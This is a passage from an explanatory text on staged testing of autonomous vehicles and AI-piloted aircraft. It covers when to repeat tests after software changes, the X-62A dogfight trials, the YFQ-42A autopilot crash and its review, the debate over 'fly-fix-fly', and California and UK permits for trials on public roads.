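The calls "hold" and "abort" are enough for most situations. "Hold" keeps the vehicle where it can safely wait, for a time stated on the test card. "Abort" ends the run with the prepared response, such as braking or climbing to a safe height. After the loss of a small remotely controlled model aircraft, Boeing's reviewers recommended telling the whole team about every abort or changed card as it happens. They also recommended having someone other than the pilot run the test, because the two jobs require attention to different things.

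After some events, the team should go back at least one stage:

- A safeguard had to act when the plan did not call for it.
- The vehicle did something outside the written prediction, even if it was harmless.
- A safeguard responded late or not at all.
- The software, payload, site or crew changed in a way that the earlier evidence does not cover.

How far back engineers go depends on where they can reproduce the problem. They may be able to reproduce a late command on the bench but need the track for a skid. If a live run contradicts the simulation, the simulation is usually wrong, and the Department of Defense says to repair it and repeat the affected tests. Suppose the simulation assumes that a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops from 15 metres per second in 22.5 metres, but on the track it takes 28 metres. Any simulated run in which the car braked from that speed and stopped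 with less than 5.5 metres to spare is then in doubt.

### What to repeat after a software change

A test result applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Retraining a neural network may change millions of its internal numbers at once, and developers can't identify which behaviours stayed the same. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 1,000 simulated cases and the new one fails 8. Although the new version has fewer failures, all eight may be in cases that the old one passed, including cases the team has already tried with a real vehicle.

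Small changes to hand-written code can also have distant effects. If a new feature makes the planner take 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels another 3 metres before it responds, even though the planner makes the same decisions as before.

The team can decide what to repeat by tracing what the changed part can affect, and returning to the earliest stage that tested it:

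| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording on a screen that no safeguard or operator relies on | A brief bench check |
| Route planner, isolated from the monitor | The simulated cases, the bench timing and some slow runs |
| Retrained vision model | Recorded sensor data first, then the live runs for each hazard it must recognise |
| Autopilot or braking software | Everything from simulation onward, including the backup manoeuvres and the buffer |
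| Heavier payload | The weight and balance check, then the stopping or handling runs |

The simulated cases take few enough resources that the team can repeat them all after every change. The team should also add new ones, since developers may tune the software to a set that never changes. Live runs are harder to repeat, and a few dozen will reveal a badly broken update but not a rare fault.

Frequent updates are much easier to accept when the vehicle carries a proven monitor. The Department of Defense then accepts less evidence about the autonomy, which makes sense for dangers the monitor can detect.

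### The AI dogfights on the X-62A

The best-known build-up of this kind took place in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme between 2020 and 2023. The programme's AI went from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022 it flew several times on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried Guardrails.

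The teams first ran their software in simulation and then with real hardware connected to the simulation. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology flew a new type of neural network within six months, while others in the programme could take years.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen of the Air Force Test Pilot School, quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), said the team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and finished with the aircraft flying nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (1,930 km/h).

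The order makes sense given who controls the distance. When the AI is defending, the human pilot is usually behind it and can back off, but when it attacks, the AI does the chasing. In a nose-to-nose pass, the gap closes so fast that neither side has much time to correct a mistake. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered 610 metres in 1.1 seconds, less than half the 2.5 seconds assumed earlier for a human takeover. A safety pilot could not have relied on reacting in time from that distance. The team needed to fix a minimum distance beforehand and have a pilot who would act well before the aircraft reached it.

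Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. Even if this is true of all 21 test flights, it is consistent with a takeover being needed on up to 13 percent of flights. The evidence is weaker still because the software kept changing, with more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed across the 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

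The Department of Defense requires comprehensive tests when critical software changes. The X-62A could still fly again quickly because its safety trips take control away from the AI when the aircraft exceeds a limit. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update the AI after a flight and fly the new version within hours. The programme is good evidence that people can test changing AI in a fast aircraft without an accident if it has a trip system and trained pilots on board, though it provides little evidence about the reliability of any particular version of the AI.

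### Collaborative combat aircraft

The dogfights were an experiment on one aircraft. The US Air Force now plans to have 500 combat-ready collaborative combat aircraft by 2032, and 1,000 overall. These uncrewed jets are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out broad instructions from the fighters' pilots. They have no room for a safety pilot, so their tests depend more heavily on the other safeguards.

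The Air Force is testing two models, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. The YFQ-42A began ground tests on 7 May 2025, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Moves Into Ground Testing of New YFQ-42A CCA* (2025), and flew that August. The company tested the aircraft's mission autonomy software later. Its *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes a test in which staff switched the software on from a ground station. A person on the ground then sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours.

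Testers next moved the person giving the commands into another aircraft. In November 2025 Lockheed Martin (2025) announced that an F-22 pilot flying from Nellis Air Force Base had directed a different drone. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot did the same with a YFQ-44A, as Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The pilot sent general instructions, and the drone's software determined how to carry them out.

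The flight involved a single YFQ-44A and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. These limits avoided most of the dangers while the team tried a new way of giving commands. Singsit (2026) noted in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the autonomy software. Outsiders therefore can't judge how demanding the test was.

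Weapons tests also replaced part of the hazard with simulation. In July 2026 the YFQ-44A carried out a live-fire test at Edwards against a simulated target. The YFQ-42A then fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The missile was real, so the range still had to clear the area where it could come down.

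### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, at about 1 p.m., a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. The company stopped flying the type the same day, according to its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), and a joint review with the Air Force followed. Ground tests continued meanwhile.

The review traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The aircraft was a total loss, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, and technical authorities approved the changes. A spokesman told Defense One (2026) that flights resumed on 20 May, the day before the announcement. The pause lasted just over six weeks.

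An invented example shows why such an error is dangerous. If the centre of gravity of a 3,000-kilogram aircraft is 10 centimetres further back than the autopilot is set up for, the weight tips the nose up with a torque of 3,000 × 9.8 × 0.1, or about 2,900 newton-metres. A tail 4 metres behind must push up with about 740 newtons of extra force. If the aircraft is also 10 percent heavier than expected, it needs about 5 percent more speed to stay in the air. The autopilot may have time to correct itself at high altitude, but an aircraft sinking at 5 metres per second from a height of 30 metres reaches the ground in 6 seconds.

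The autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy, the "AI pilot" that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). The crash therefore came from the system that handles basic flight. A team that expects surprises only from the AI may test the autopilot too lightly. Switching on the AI only at a safe height would not have helped, because the autopilot has to fly the take-off.

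The harm to people was contained, probably in large part because the test took place at a desert site. On the day of the crash, before it knew the cause, the company said that its safeguards had worked, but none of them prevented the loss of the aircraft.

Putting scales under the wheels is a cheap way to catch some errors of this kind, because they give the true weight and balance. If the nosewheel carries 300 kilograms and the main wheels, 4 metres further back, carry 2,700, the centre of gravity is 300 × 4 ÷ 3,000 = 0.4 metres ahead of the main wheels. The team can compare this with the autopilot's figure before take-off. This check would catch a wrong stored value, but the team would need a simulation to catch a calculation that goes wrong as fuel burns or the aircraft speeds up. The company did not explain in its statement where in the calculation the error arose.

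### How fast to test

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter programmes for the Air Force, defended the pace after the crash. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* reports that he said the response validated accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". In his view, the programme is set up to learn, even from "failing forward". The programme could also continue with a second aircraft type, the YFQ-44A, which operational airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, flew in an exercise the week of the crash.

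More test flights make it more likely that a rare fault will appear before the aircraft enter service. If a fault destroys an aircraft once in 100 flights, 30 test flights have only a 26 percent chance of revealing it, while 300 have a 95 percent chance. If the fault went undetected, a fleet of 500 aircraft flying once a day would lose about five on the first day, which would cost much more than losing one over a desert during testing.

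The Department of Defense's guidebook takes the opposing view. It warns against both "fly-fix-fly" and an impatient "fail fast" culture, which produces fragile solutions that then fail in ways that endanger people. A quick repair may remove the fault that caused one crash but leave related faults in place, so the guidebook objects to using crashes as a substitute for analysis. It still tells teams to test early and often, and it accepts higher technical risk in experiments as long as the team documents it.

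Buse and Kraus defend "fly-fix-fly" for small uncrewed prototypes when the risk to people is acceptable, since building another aircraft can cost less than years of prediction. Aviation used the method from the Wright brothers until the 1940s, and gave it up as deaths and development costs rose. The argument about deaths is much weaker when no crew is on board, provided that the range protects everyone on the ground.

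But their own four accidents only weakly support learning by crashing. Schedule pressure, real or perceived, was the most common theme, followed by inexperienced teams. The lessons include measuring wind at the right height, rehearsing the launch properly and separating the jobs of pilot and test conductor. A team could have learned most of these from a careful rehearsal. Teams did learn some things from the flights that would have been hard to learn otherwise, such as how a very small autopilot copes with real gusts.

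The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Flying often is right when the harm to people is bounded and only flight can reveal the remaining unknowns, but it is wasteful when a set of scales, a bench test or a practice run would have found the fault. Before each flight, a team can ask what it would learn from losing the aircraft and whether it could learn that on the ground.

### From a closed track to public roads

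Road vehicles eventually have to leave the test range for public roads, where they meet many hazards at once. A company can limit the new hazards by starting with a few streets, a low top speed, daylight and dry weather, then relaxing one of these limits at a time, but it can't clear the road of people who never agreed to take part.

California divides the move onto public roads into stages, with separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A company must first test its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the roads they will use. It can then apply to test on public roads with a trained driver behind the wheel. A second permit allows tests with nobody in the driver's seat. For this permit, the company must notify the local authorities and have both a communication link to a remote operator and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the vehicle.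 A third permit covers deployment, meaning use by the public outside a test. Carrying paying passengers also requires permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

Britain does not require a special permit for trials with a safety driver. A company can run a trial on any public road if it has a roadworthy vehicle, insurance and a safety driver who meets the conditions described earlier. But a passenger service without a safety driver needs a permit under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and a service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority.

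California's approach gives the regulator an earlier chance to refuse, while Britain's relies more on the company's own judgement at first. Under either system, a safety driver protects people only while paying attention, as the Tempe crash showed.

A crash-free record with a safety driver is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a company drives 50,000 miles (80,000 kilometres) without a crash, the result is still consistent with a true rate of one crash per 16,700 miles. The Autoware tests at Mcity implied that an average driver has about one per 330,000 miles, so the vehicle could still be 20 times worse. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it matches the average driver would take about a million miles without a crash. Even then, the record would reflect the safety driver's interventions as well as the vehicle's driving. Before removing the safety driver, engineers should replay every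 takeover in simulation and count the crashes that would have happened without it.

Regulators can also send a company back to an earlier stage. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the California DMV suspended the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing but left in place its permit for testing with a safety driver.
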